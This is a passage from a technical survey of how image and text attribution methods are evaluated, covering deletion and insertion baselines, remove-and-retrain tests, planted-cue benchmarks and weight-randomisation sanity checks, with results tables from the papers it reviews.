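Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. On degradation, it scored slightly better than IBA on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on VGG-16. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation score, while the other methods ran with the settings their authors suggested. IBA's lead of 0.009 on VGG-16 is therefore weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

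IBA's lead is much larger on the boxes, 0.620 against 0.468 on ResNet-50. But people drew the boxes around what they considered the object, so this score measures plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A faithful map would highlight the road, which lies outside the box, and score lower for it.

How well one-at-a-time removal scores depends heavily on the masking test. With 8-pixel tiles, it scored perfectly on Sensitivity-n for small n, but its degradation score on ResNet-50 was only 0.162. This is probably because photographs contain redundant evidence. If a dog's nose and ear are each enough for the model to answer "dog", hiding either one changes little, and both get low scores. The degradation test hides many tiles together, so its result depends on combinations that one-at-a-time removal never tries.

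### Ranking with and without the sign

In June 2026, Murphy and Shrestha tested Reveal-IG, which follows a path of narrowing noise, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They used the same blurred image as the fill for both tests and subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so higher is better. They ranked the pixels in two ways, by the size of the score regardless of sign and by positive scores only. These are the results for ResNet-50, with 95% confidence intervals:

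| Method | Ranked by size | Ranked by positive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blur-IG | 0.199 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.004 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 ± 0.008 | 0.234 ± 0.009 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 ± 0.008 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 ± 0.007 | 0.104 ± 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.080 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.005 |
| Gradient | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.004 ± 0.004 |

Blur-IG and Guided IG are variants of integrated gradients. Blur-IG follows a path from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp original, and Guided IG adapts its path to avoid noisy gradients.

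SmoothGrad's result falls from 0.165 to 0.020 when the test counts only positive attribution scores. Its result is twice that of integrated gradients in the first column and about a quarter of it in the second. The maps are the same in both columns, so the whole change comes from how the test turns attribution scores into an order.

The meaning of a gradient's sign probably explains most of this. If a dark pixel supports the class, brightening it would lower the output, so its gradient is negative and a ranking by positive scores puts it at the bottom. Integrated gradients multiply the slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the pixel is darker than the baseline, that difference is also negative, so the score is positive. Ranking by positive scores therefore suits methods whose sign shows support for the class. SmoothGrad's sign shows only whether brightening the pixel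 would raise or lower the output.

Reveal-IG's lead in the second column is far larger than the intervals, and its lead was even larger on a vision transformer, where it scored 0.495 ± 0.015 against 0.269 ± 0.010 for Blur-IG. In the first column, the difference between Blur-IG and Reveal-IG on ResNet-50 is well within the intervals. Blur-IG may also have benefited from the fill. Murphy and Shrestha limited its blur to a standard deviation of 10 because the default of 50 did worse. The test's blurred image also used 10, so Blur-IG's path starts from practically the same image as the insertion test.

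Reveal-IG also did best on Sensitivity-n, with a correlation of 0.080 ± 0.004 on ResNet-50, against 0.036 ± 0.004 for Guided IG. But even at a correlation of 0.08, the summed scores account for less than 1% of the variation in how much the model's output drops.

The intervals reflect only which photographs were in the sample. Using a different fill can change the results much more.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

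In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs. They repeated the test with a range of baselines, using 11 across their experiments. Some baselines add noise, while others use a single colour, average or shuffle nearby pixels, or keep only part of the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, so a researcher could, possibly without realising it, make a method look good by choosing a baseline that favours it.

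The insertion rankings looked much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly restored image was for the network, using the distance between the network's internal representation of that image and its representation of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from images that were far off-distribution, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from images still close to normal.

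The insertion ranking is stable across baselines because the test starts with an image made entirely of baseline. Whichever baseline is used, a map scores well if adding its highest-ranked pixels produces an image familiar to the network within a few steps. The stable ranking therefore depends mainly on how the network handles unfamiliar images, and it may not carry over to ordinary photographs. On a vision transformer, even the insertion ranking changed somewhat with the baseline.

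Novello and colleagues had already preferred deletion in 2022 because it stays closer to the original photograph. They also noticed that deletion favours sharp maps that pick out a few decisive regions, while insertion favours broader maps that include secondary evidence. When they used a finer image grid for their HSIC method, its deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. They say this is why HSIC led on deletion and RISE led on insertion.

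The same pattern appeared in a different task, where a network labels every pixel of an image. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared four methods. A method that hides one region at a time did best on deletion, and a gradient-based method with broader maps did best on insertion. They chose not to rank methods by insertion alone.

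Deletion also produces off-distribution images, because removing scattered pixels leaves the image speckled. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined this by adding random masking to a comparison of attribution methods. It concludes that the output falls both because the missing pixels carried information and because the remaining ones are isolated. A map with scattered high scores can therefore get a steeper curve than the lost information alone would produce.

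### Why a linear model is enough to cause disagreement

The baseline matters even for very simple models. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (0.1, 2), where the output is 2.3:

| Change | Average effect on the output when made to x₁ | When made to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero | −0.3 | −2 |
| Add random noise between 0 and 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

x₂ matters more when features are set to zero, because it contributes 2 of the 2.3, but x₁ matters more when noise is added, because the output changes three times as fast with x₁ as with x₂. In any linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while adding noise changes it in proportion to the weight alone.

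Picard and colleagues turn this into two propositions about linear models. They prove that with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, gradient × input, one-at-a-time removal and RISE all give the best possible deletion order. With added noise, they state, the gradient and SmoothGrad give the best order. The results differ because contribution differs from sensitivity, as in the example of the investor's capital, and not because of sampling error or strange images.

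The second proposition needs a correction. The noise is never negative, so adding it raises the output when the weight is positive, but the best deletion order is the one that keeps the output lowest. In the example, adding noise to x₁ first gives average outputs of 2.3, 3.8 and 4.3. Adding it to x₂ first gives 2.3, 2.8 and 4.3, which is a smaller area, so starting with x₂ gets the better deletion score with both baselines. The choice of baseline changes which method wins here only if the test measures the size of the change regardless of direction, or if the program subtracts the noise. With subtraction, starting with x₁ gives 2.3, 0.8 and 0.3, while starting with x₂ gives 2.3, 1.8 and 0.3, so starting with x₁ scores better.

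### Looking for a neutral baseline

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information without producing images unfamiliar to the network. The existing baselines they tested did one at the expense of the other. With most of them, the network also confidently predicted a class for an image consisting only of the baseline, when it should have favored none.

Filling gaps with realistic content from a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the program removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, because that fits the rest of the picture. If the program removes the dog, the model may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". Neither the snow nor the dog would then appear to matter on the deletion curve.

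Their solution is to compute a separate baseline image for each network. An optimisation procedure searches for an image for which all the activations feeding the network's last layer are zero. It keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and adjusts only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes appear. The resulting image looks different for every network, which supports their argument that an image that looks empty to a person may contain evidence for a network.

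This baseline balanced removing information against staying close to normal images better than the existing ones did. But the comparison partly favours it by design, because Picard and colleagues measure remaining information by the strength of the network's raw class scores, and their procedure suppresses the activations that produce those scores. The procedure also works on the whole image, while a deletion test pastes pieces of the baseline into a photograph, where their edges may create new evidence. A better balance also doesn't show that the ranking from the new baseline is correct.

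### Subtracting one curve from the other

Another approach is to keep the usual baselines and change the score. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, observe that ways of removing features range from inserting an average colour to realistic inpainting. Their symmetric relevance gain is the area under the curve when the least relevant features are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first. For "not good", ranking "not" first gives 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, and ranking "good" first gives −0.25.

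The subtraction can cancel effects that a baseline has on both curves. For example, if black patches lower the output by the same amount wherever they are, both areas shrink equally and their difference stays the same. Effects that depend on which pixels the program hides remain, such as when a black patch looks like part of another object. Blücher and colleagues tested the combined score with 40 ways of removing features and report that it ranks methods consistently.

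Picard and colleagues tried the same score with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines, and the ranking of the methods still changed with the baseline. They think the earlier result was more stable because its baselines removed relatively little information. The two findings are compatible, since subtraction appears to help among mild baselines but the choice of baseline still matters.

### Training a method on the test

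The deletion and insertion areas are numbers, so a program can optimise them. In October 2026, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel introduced Ra-NEM in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce maps with a large insertion area, while the classifier stays fixed. The second network takes the classifier's internal activations as input and gives every pixel a score.

The training rests on writing the insertion area as an average. Apart from the starting point, it is the mean probability of the class when the top 1, 2, 3 and so on up to all d pixels are visible. For "not good" and the class "negative", ranking "not" first gives (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70, and ranking "good" first gives (0.10 + 0.80)/2 = 0.45. A photograph has far too many pixels to try every step, but a random k gives an unbiased estimate of the average. Each training step works as follows:

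1. The second network scores all the pixels of a training photograph.
2. The program draws six values of k. For each one, it adds random Gumbel noise to the scores and keeps the k highest pixels.
3. It fills the other pixels with zero, blur or noise, chosen at random, and runs the classifier.
4. It adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full photograph.

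Like L2X, Ra-NEM needs a smooth substitute for an abrupt choice, so it computes gradients using a curve centred on the k-th highest score. It sorts the noisy scores once, because L2X's k separate draws are too slow for thousands of pixels.

Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 photographs, which took about 12 minutes for ResNet-50. After that, an explanation took 0.003 seconds, compared with 9.2 seconds for RISE. They then scored the methods on 1,000 other photographs by the insertion area minus the deletion area, with blur as the fill for insertion and zero for deletion:

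| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the four networks and fifth on VGG-16, where RISE came first. Ra-NEM can still lose despite being trained on the score, because it predicts the map for a new photograph in one pass, while RISE runs the classifier on thousands of altered copies of that photograph.

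Møller and colleagues address the baseline problem by scoring three methods on ConvNeXt with noise, zero and blur as separate fills. Ra-NEM did best with each fill, and they describe the ranking as stable, but even in their results the order of RISE and integrated gradients depends on the fill. RISE wins with each fill used alone, for example by 0.267 to 0.191 with zero, but loses by 0.253 to 0.332 in the standard test, which combines blur and zero.

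A more convincing check varied the fill during training. A version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise had never seen blur or zeros as a fill, yet it scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt in the standard test, close to the full version's 0.468. Ra-NEM's success therefore doesn't come from learning the peculiarities of the fills in the test.

The other checks are weaker evidence of faithfulness. Møller and colleagues measured how much of a photograph they had to set to zero before the predicted class changed. On ResNet-50, the share was 16.8% with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24.2% with RISE's and 31.3% with that of integrated gradients. But this is another deletion test, and Ra-NEM also used zero as a fill in training. Ra-NEM's maps also changed less than those of the other methods when the input changed slightly, but a stable map can be wrong.

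Randomising the classifier's weights left Ra-NEM's maps with almost no resemblance to the originals (rank correlation 0.051). Maps that depend on the classifier should change in this way, but they would also be expected to change if the second network received scrambled activations unlike anything in its training. For this reason, Schulz and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the check is not very informative for a trained version of IBA.

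When a method is trained to do well on a test, a high score shows mainly that the training worked. A good insertion score is at least some independent evidence for a method with a different aim, such as integrated gradients. Ra-NEM looks for any arrangement of visible pixels that raises the probability of the class. The score rises whether those pixels are the evidence that the classifier uses in the full photograph or form a shape that happens to raise the probability when the rest of the image is missing, like the oval that looks like a balloon. Møller and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and present the method as a good one provided that the areas under the test curves measure something desirable.

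Ra-NEM's scores also give only a ranking. For "not good", it would aim to rank "not" above "good" for the class "negative", but the scores wouldn't show how much either word contributed or that "good" might count against the class. The map is useful for finding which pixels preserve the classifier's answer when the others are masked, but finding out how the classifier uses the intact photograph requires evidence from a test that doesn't resemble the training.

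## Retraining, planted answers and scrambled weights

When hiding pixels lowers a network's output, the pixels may have contained evidence for that output, or the network may be reacting to the gaps in the photograph. One way to tell which is to train a new network on photographs with pixels hidden. Researchers also build data or networks whose important features they know in advance, or scramble a network's weights and check whether its heat maps change.

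### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
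4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Low accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method, because it means the new classifier couldn't make up for the missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout and trained five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed.

The original network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the original network was trained on, not from lost information.

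These are the accuracies in percent after removing the top 90% of pixels and retraining:

| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
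| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |
| (Nothing removed) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than chance. Plain SmoothGrad did worse still on Food 101, where the retrained network reached 83.14% accuracy without the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than chance on all three datasets.

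The sign of the scores explains a small part of this. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, made the three basic methods slightly better than chance, but still far short of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. They left the rest unexplained, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

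VarGrad's success is surprising, because it gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the new network gets only the top 10% of pixels. On ImageNet, accuracy was 53.38% with VarGrad's top pixels and 63.60% with random ones, even though removing VarGrad's pixels had done the most damage. The shape of the selection may explain both results, because random pixels sample the whole photograph and a compact patch covers only part of it. On the other two datasets, VarGrad's pixels were more useful than random ones.

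### The new network is not the one explained

In the collection of reviews where "good" and an exclamation mark always occur together, the model checks only for "good", so a faithful explanation marks only that word. If we remove "good" and retrain, the new model can use the exclamation mark and keep its full accuracy. ROAR then counts the faithful explanation as a failure. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

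Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate differs from the one they explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network too. To account for redundant features, they remove more and more of the input and look for the sudden drop in accuracy that should come when the last copy is removed.

They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label, using the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the useless features were gone. This is good evidence that retraining prevents misleading drops in accuracy when useless features are removed. But the reply about redundancy works only if the explanation ranks all the copies highly.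 In the reviews, an explanation that marks both "good" and the exclamation mark would get a better ROAR score than the faithful one.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives essentially this counterexample. Each input consists of two coin tosses, and the label equals the first. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second toss. A faithful explanation ranks the second toss higher, so ROAR removes it, and a model retrained without it predicts the label perfectly from the first. An explanation that always ranks the first toss higher, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score because the retrained model can only guess. ROAR therefore measures which features contain information about the label, and these may not be the features a particular network uses.

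### When the hole gives the class away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task where the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR removes it. The new network then sees a hole on the left or on the right and still gets every answer right, so the good map gets a bad score. (The selector networks described earlier can hide a code in their choice of features in much the same way.)

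Rong and colleagues separate the information in the hole from the information in the remaining pixels. If X′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask, which records the removed pixels, then

I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X′)

The left side is what the new network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, and only this term should affect the score. The second term is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

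In the example of the object on the left or right, the remaining pixels provide 0 bits and the mask provides 1. If the hole is filled with a fixed colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is 0 and the new network gets the whole bit. If the filling makes the hole invisible, the third term is 1 bit and the new network gets 0 bits.

Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from the most revealing attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A ROAR score can therefore depend mostly on the shapes of the masks.

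They remedy this by filling the holes less visibly. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages.

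Removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first should rank attribution methods similarly. Rong and colleagues compared the two orders for eight methods on CIFAR-10:

| Rank correlation between | Fixed colour | New filling |
|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining and not retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
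| Retraining and not retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the ranking with the new filling, so the resulting test, called ROAD for "remove and debias", omits retraining. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

The filling also changed how the methods ranked. Rong and colleagues applied SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad to integrated gradients. When they removed the most relevant pixels first and filled them with a fixed colour, VarGrad did best of the three and SmoothGrad worst, much as in ROAR's original experiments. The new filling reversed the order. The advantage of squaring may depend on how the removed pixels are filled, at least for integrated gradients on these small images.

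Better agreement doesn't prove that the new ranking is right, since both removal orders now use the same filling. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out.

### Better scores for blurry maps

Song and colleagues found a bias that ROAD doesn't remove. They blurred heat maps slightly before using them to choose which pixels to remove. The blur doesn't use the network or the photograph, so it can't add information about how the network decides. Yet across three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

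This alone doesn't prove that the tests are wrong, because blurring can make the existing information easier to use even though it adds none. If a map scores every pixel correctly apart from random noise, averaging over neighbours removes some of the noise and improves the ranking.

Another of their experiments is more damaging to ROAR because it uses no heat map. Retraining on photographs of birds with a random half of the pixels removed gave an accuracy of 71.0%, while removing one randomly placed rectangle that covered half of the image gave 28.2%. Neither choice uses any information about the network, but by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a much better explanation. Across the attribution methods, a measure of how speckled their maps were accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

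Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tend to remove compact regions, so this bias may account for much of their lead. It also fits a result for the information-based methods. When Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 in their InputIBA paper, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps scored slightly better than IBA and InputIBA. After they smoothed InputIBA's maps, it scored about as well as those two methods.

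### Fine-tuning on random holes

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid both unfamiliar images and leaks. It trains a copy of the network a little further on inputs with random parts hidden, up to a fixed share of the input. The same copy evaluates every attribution method, so it can't learn the shapes that a particular method produces. The test hides a random part of the highest-scoring features and never hides more of the input than the training limit.

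To check the test, they needed explanations whose order of quality they knew, so they took one method's maps and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each map with noise. A good test should rank the maps with less noise higher. When the test removes the most relevant features first, −1 in the table means that it ordered the maps correctly, and +1 means that it ordered them exactly backwards.

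| Test | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.81 | −0.97 | −0.68 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 | −0.66 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, placing pure noise above the original map. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to class information leaking through the mask and possibly to poor training of the new networks. A compact hole can therefore shift a ROAR score in either direction, because it removes more of the object but its shape may also reveal the class. All four tests ranked the maps correctly when they removed the least relevant features first.

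In two of the three columns, hiding a random part of the top features was enough for a perfect ordering, and fine-tuning mattered only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. The check is also fairly easy, because a test that detects noise in one method's maps may still fail to rank two methods that produce different kinds of maps. F-Fidelity evaluates a fine-tuned copy of the network, which may have learned to rely on different features than the original, although it starts much closer to the original than a network trained from scratch.

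### Planting the answer in the data

Planting a cue in the images avoids the need for masking. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of similar bird species and labelled each one A or B at random, so the bird could not be used to predict the label. They then altered every photograph with one of the two labels by adding a watermark or noise, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness or hue. A network can predict the labels better than chance only by using the alteration.

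The random labels are essential. In an earlier benchmark, each class of animal always appeared with its own kind of background, and the designers treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone.

They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, almost all the attribution should fall on the area where the alteration can appear. This applies to unaltered photographs too, because a network may recognise one class by the absence of a watermark.

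None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on an area that covered 40% of the image, where evenly spread scores would have placed 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, covers parts of the image with grey patches, which can easily hide a watermark but can't create a missing one.

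SHAP's attribution to watermarks grew as they became more visible, while the other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. This pattern is unhelpful for finding hidden flaws in a dataset, because a person would notice an obvious watermark without help.

They also made the labels partly predictable from the species. Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, the species alone allows 70%, and the alteration allows 100%. The Shapley formula then divides the gain in accuracy into ½·[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.40 for the alteration and ½·[(0.7 − 0.5) + 0] = 0.10 for the bird, so the alteration should get at least 80% of the credit. SHAP's scores followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than the first experiment, because the benchmark divides accuracy over many images while SHAP divides the output for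 one image, and the two divisions need not agree.

(FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, uses computer-generated birds. A program can draw the same bird without its wings, for example, and the change in the network's output gives an estimate of the wings' importance. This avoids grey patches, but removing one part at a time can still count an interaction twice, as it did for "not good".)

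### Setting the weights by hand

A network may use only part of a planted cue. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where objects in the centre and at the edge determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An evaluator who assumed it used both would have marked a faithful attribution map as wrong.

They therefore built a network and set its weights by hand. Its task is to find the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. A small group of ReLU units can output 1 for one particular whole number and 0 for all others. Three such groups, I_R, I_G and I_B, check the red, green and blue values of a pixel, and a further unit combines them:

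C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

C is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. The network counts the matching pixels for each colour and converts the counts into class probabilities. Every patch pixel therefore matters equally. Pixels of the target colour raise the probability of the class, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it.

They scored each map by its F1, which combines the share of the map's credit that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that receive credit. A method passed if its F1 was at least 0.5.

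| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values | Passed if the sign didn't count, failed if it did |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on how a program divided the image into superpixels |
| Integrated gradients, one-at-a-time removal | Passed with the true background colour as baseline, failed with black |
| IBA, Grad-CAM | Passed for pixels that support the class |

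The true background had a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people would take for black. Real photographs have no true background colour, so nobody can check whether the baseline is right. IBA was the most faithful of the methods designed to show only support for the class, but these methods can't show which pixels count against it. The evaluators also smoothed the correct answer before comparing it with these methods' maps, which are too coarse to match it pixel by pixel.

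Knowing the answer also lets researchers check the masking tests. AttributionLab ranked attribution methods by their F1 for supporting pixels and compared that ranking with the rankings from three masking tests. It used both the network described above and a version that reacts unpredictably to any colour it wasn't built for, as a trained network may do with unfamiliar images.

| Masking test | Rank correlation with the truth, predictable network | Unpredictable network |
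|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion was the least accurate of the three for both networks, and for the unpredictable network its ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. This fits the earlier finding that most of the area under an insertion curve comes from images unlike the training data. Sensitivity-n, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, was the most accurate.

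It is less clear how far results from a hand-built network apply to trained ones. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as a counterexample to the claim that a method works on any network, though a pass on one network doesn't establish that claim. But most users care about trained networks, and each detector in the hand-built one responds to exactly one of 16.8 million colours. A trained network would probably respond more gradually, which could help the methods that use gradients. The paper shows similar behaviour on a trained VGG-16, where the highlighted object can change with the baseline, but only in example images.

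Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before explaining a network, developers plant a known cue in their own data, train a network that has to use it, and check whether their attribution method finds it. Using the same kind of network and data brings the trial closer to the real task, although the planted cue may still be easier or harder to find than the unknown one.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the 2018 paper that also described VarGrad. They replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compute a new heat map at each stage. If the map stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

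Schulz and colleagues ran this check on IBA and other methods in 2020. They compared the maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Scrambling only the last layer lowered the similarity by about 0.4 for IBA and by more for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's score back through the network by fixed rules. Its maps and those from guided backpropagation remained similar even when much of the network was random. Schulz and colleagues concluded that these two methods don't explain the network's prediction faithfully.

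In the same paper's masking test on ResNet-50 with tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, however, guided backpropagation scored better (0.491) than SmoothGrad (0.485) and integrated gradients (0.401), even though the maps from those two methods did respond to the scrambled weights.

Guided backpropagation can do well on a masking test and still fail the scrambling test because it tends to highlight edges, and in most photographs many of the strong edges belong to the main object. Hiding that object lowers the output even if the map only traces outlines. A masking test shows whether the highlighted places matter to the output, but the scrambling test is needed to show whether the map depends on what the network learned. A faithful map should pass both, so failing the scrambling test counts against guided backpropagation despite its good masking score.

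However, passing the scrambling test means little on its own, because a program that draws a new random map every time would pass easily. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this kind of problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), where uninformative maps scored well.

Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map may stay similar when the last layers are scrambled, because the earlier layers remain intact. Suppose the last layer receives an activation of 10 from a dog's head and 1 from the grass, and we replace its two weights with independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The head still has the larger effect on the output in about 94% of cases. In those cases, a map that still highlights the head is correct for the scrambled network too. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking attribution methods.

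In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of the original test results may reflect the chosen tasks more than the attribution methods. This can happen with a white digit on a black background. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every background pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the maps before and after scrambling share a large blank area and the outline of the digit.

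Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to reduce the effect of random speckle. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing maps for similarity. This avoids the bias of similarity measures, but it assumes that a good method should produce a more complex map for a random network than for a trained one.

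### How far the tests agree

Guided backpropagation is not an isolated case. Schulz and colleagues and Hooker and colleagues both tested the following three methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Masking test, higher is better | ROAR accuracy with 90% removed, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 70.38% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 68.20% |
| Gradient | 0.002 | 66.75% |

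The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. The ROAR ranking deserves little weight, because its scores are close together and all worse than chance. But the results differ in more than order, since guided backpropagation and the gradient score very differently in the masking test and neither is useful according to ROAR.

Larger comparisons have had the same problem. Klein and colleagues applied 20 measures to 17 attribution methods in a 2024 benchmark called LATEC, which covered 7,560 combinations of method, measure, network and data. They warned that conflicting measures can easily produce unreliable rankings. Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, ranked highest overall, although earlier comparisons had left it out. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of 362 publications, sorted the measures into 41 groups, so a researcher who reports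 three or four measures has a lot of freedom in choosing them.

Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At least some of the explanations must therefore rank the features badly for any given purpose, and a test that scored all six methods highly would be suspect.

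Averaging many measures cancels their errors only if those errors are independent. Deletion, insertion and ROAD all hide pixels in order of score, so a method that exploits a weakness of masking can do well on all three. A good deletion score together with success at finding a planted cue is stronger evidence than three good masking scores, because the planted-cue test doesn't depend on how the network reacts to masked pixels.

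## Evidence from text models

A program can't partly remove a word the way it can dim a pixel, and deleting the word may leave a sentence that nobody would write. Gradient methods avoid deletion, but they give hundreds of slopes per word, one for each number in its embedding, and the program must reduce these to one score.

The way a method combines the numbers in a word's gradient into one score can decide the result. Suppose a word's embedding has two numbers and its gradient is (3, −3). The average of the gradient's numbers is 0, while its length as a vector is 4.2. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding and adds up the products, gives 3 if the embedding is (2, 1) and −3 if it is (1, 2). *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient length, the lowest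 from LIME and gradient × input, and a middling one from integrated gradients.

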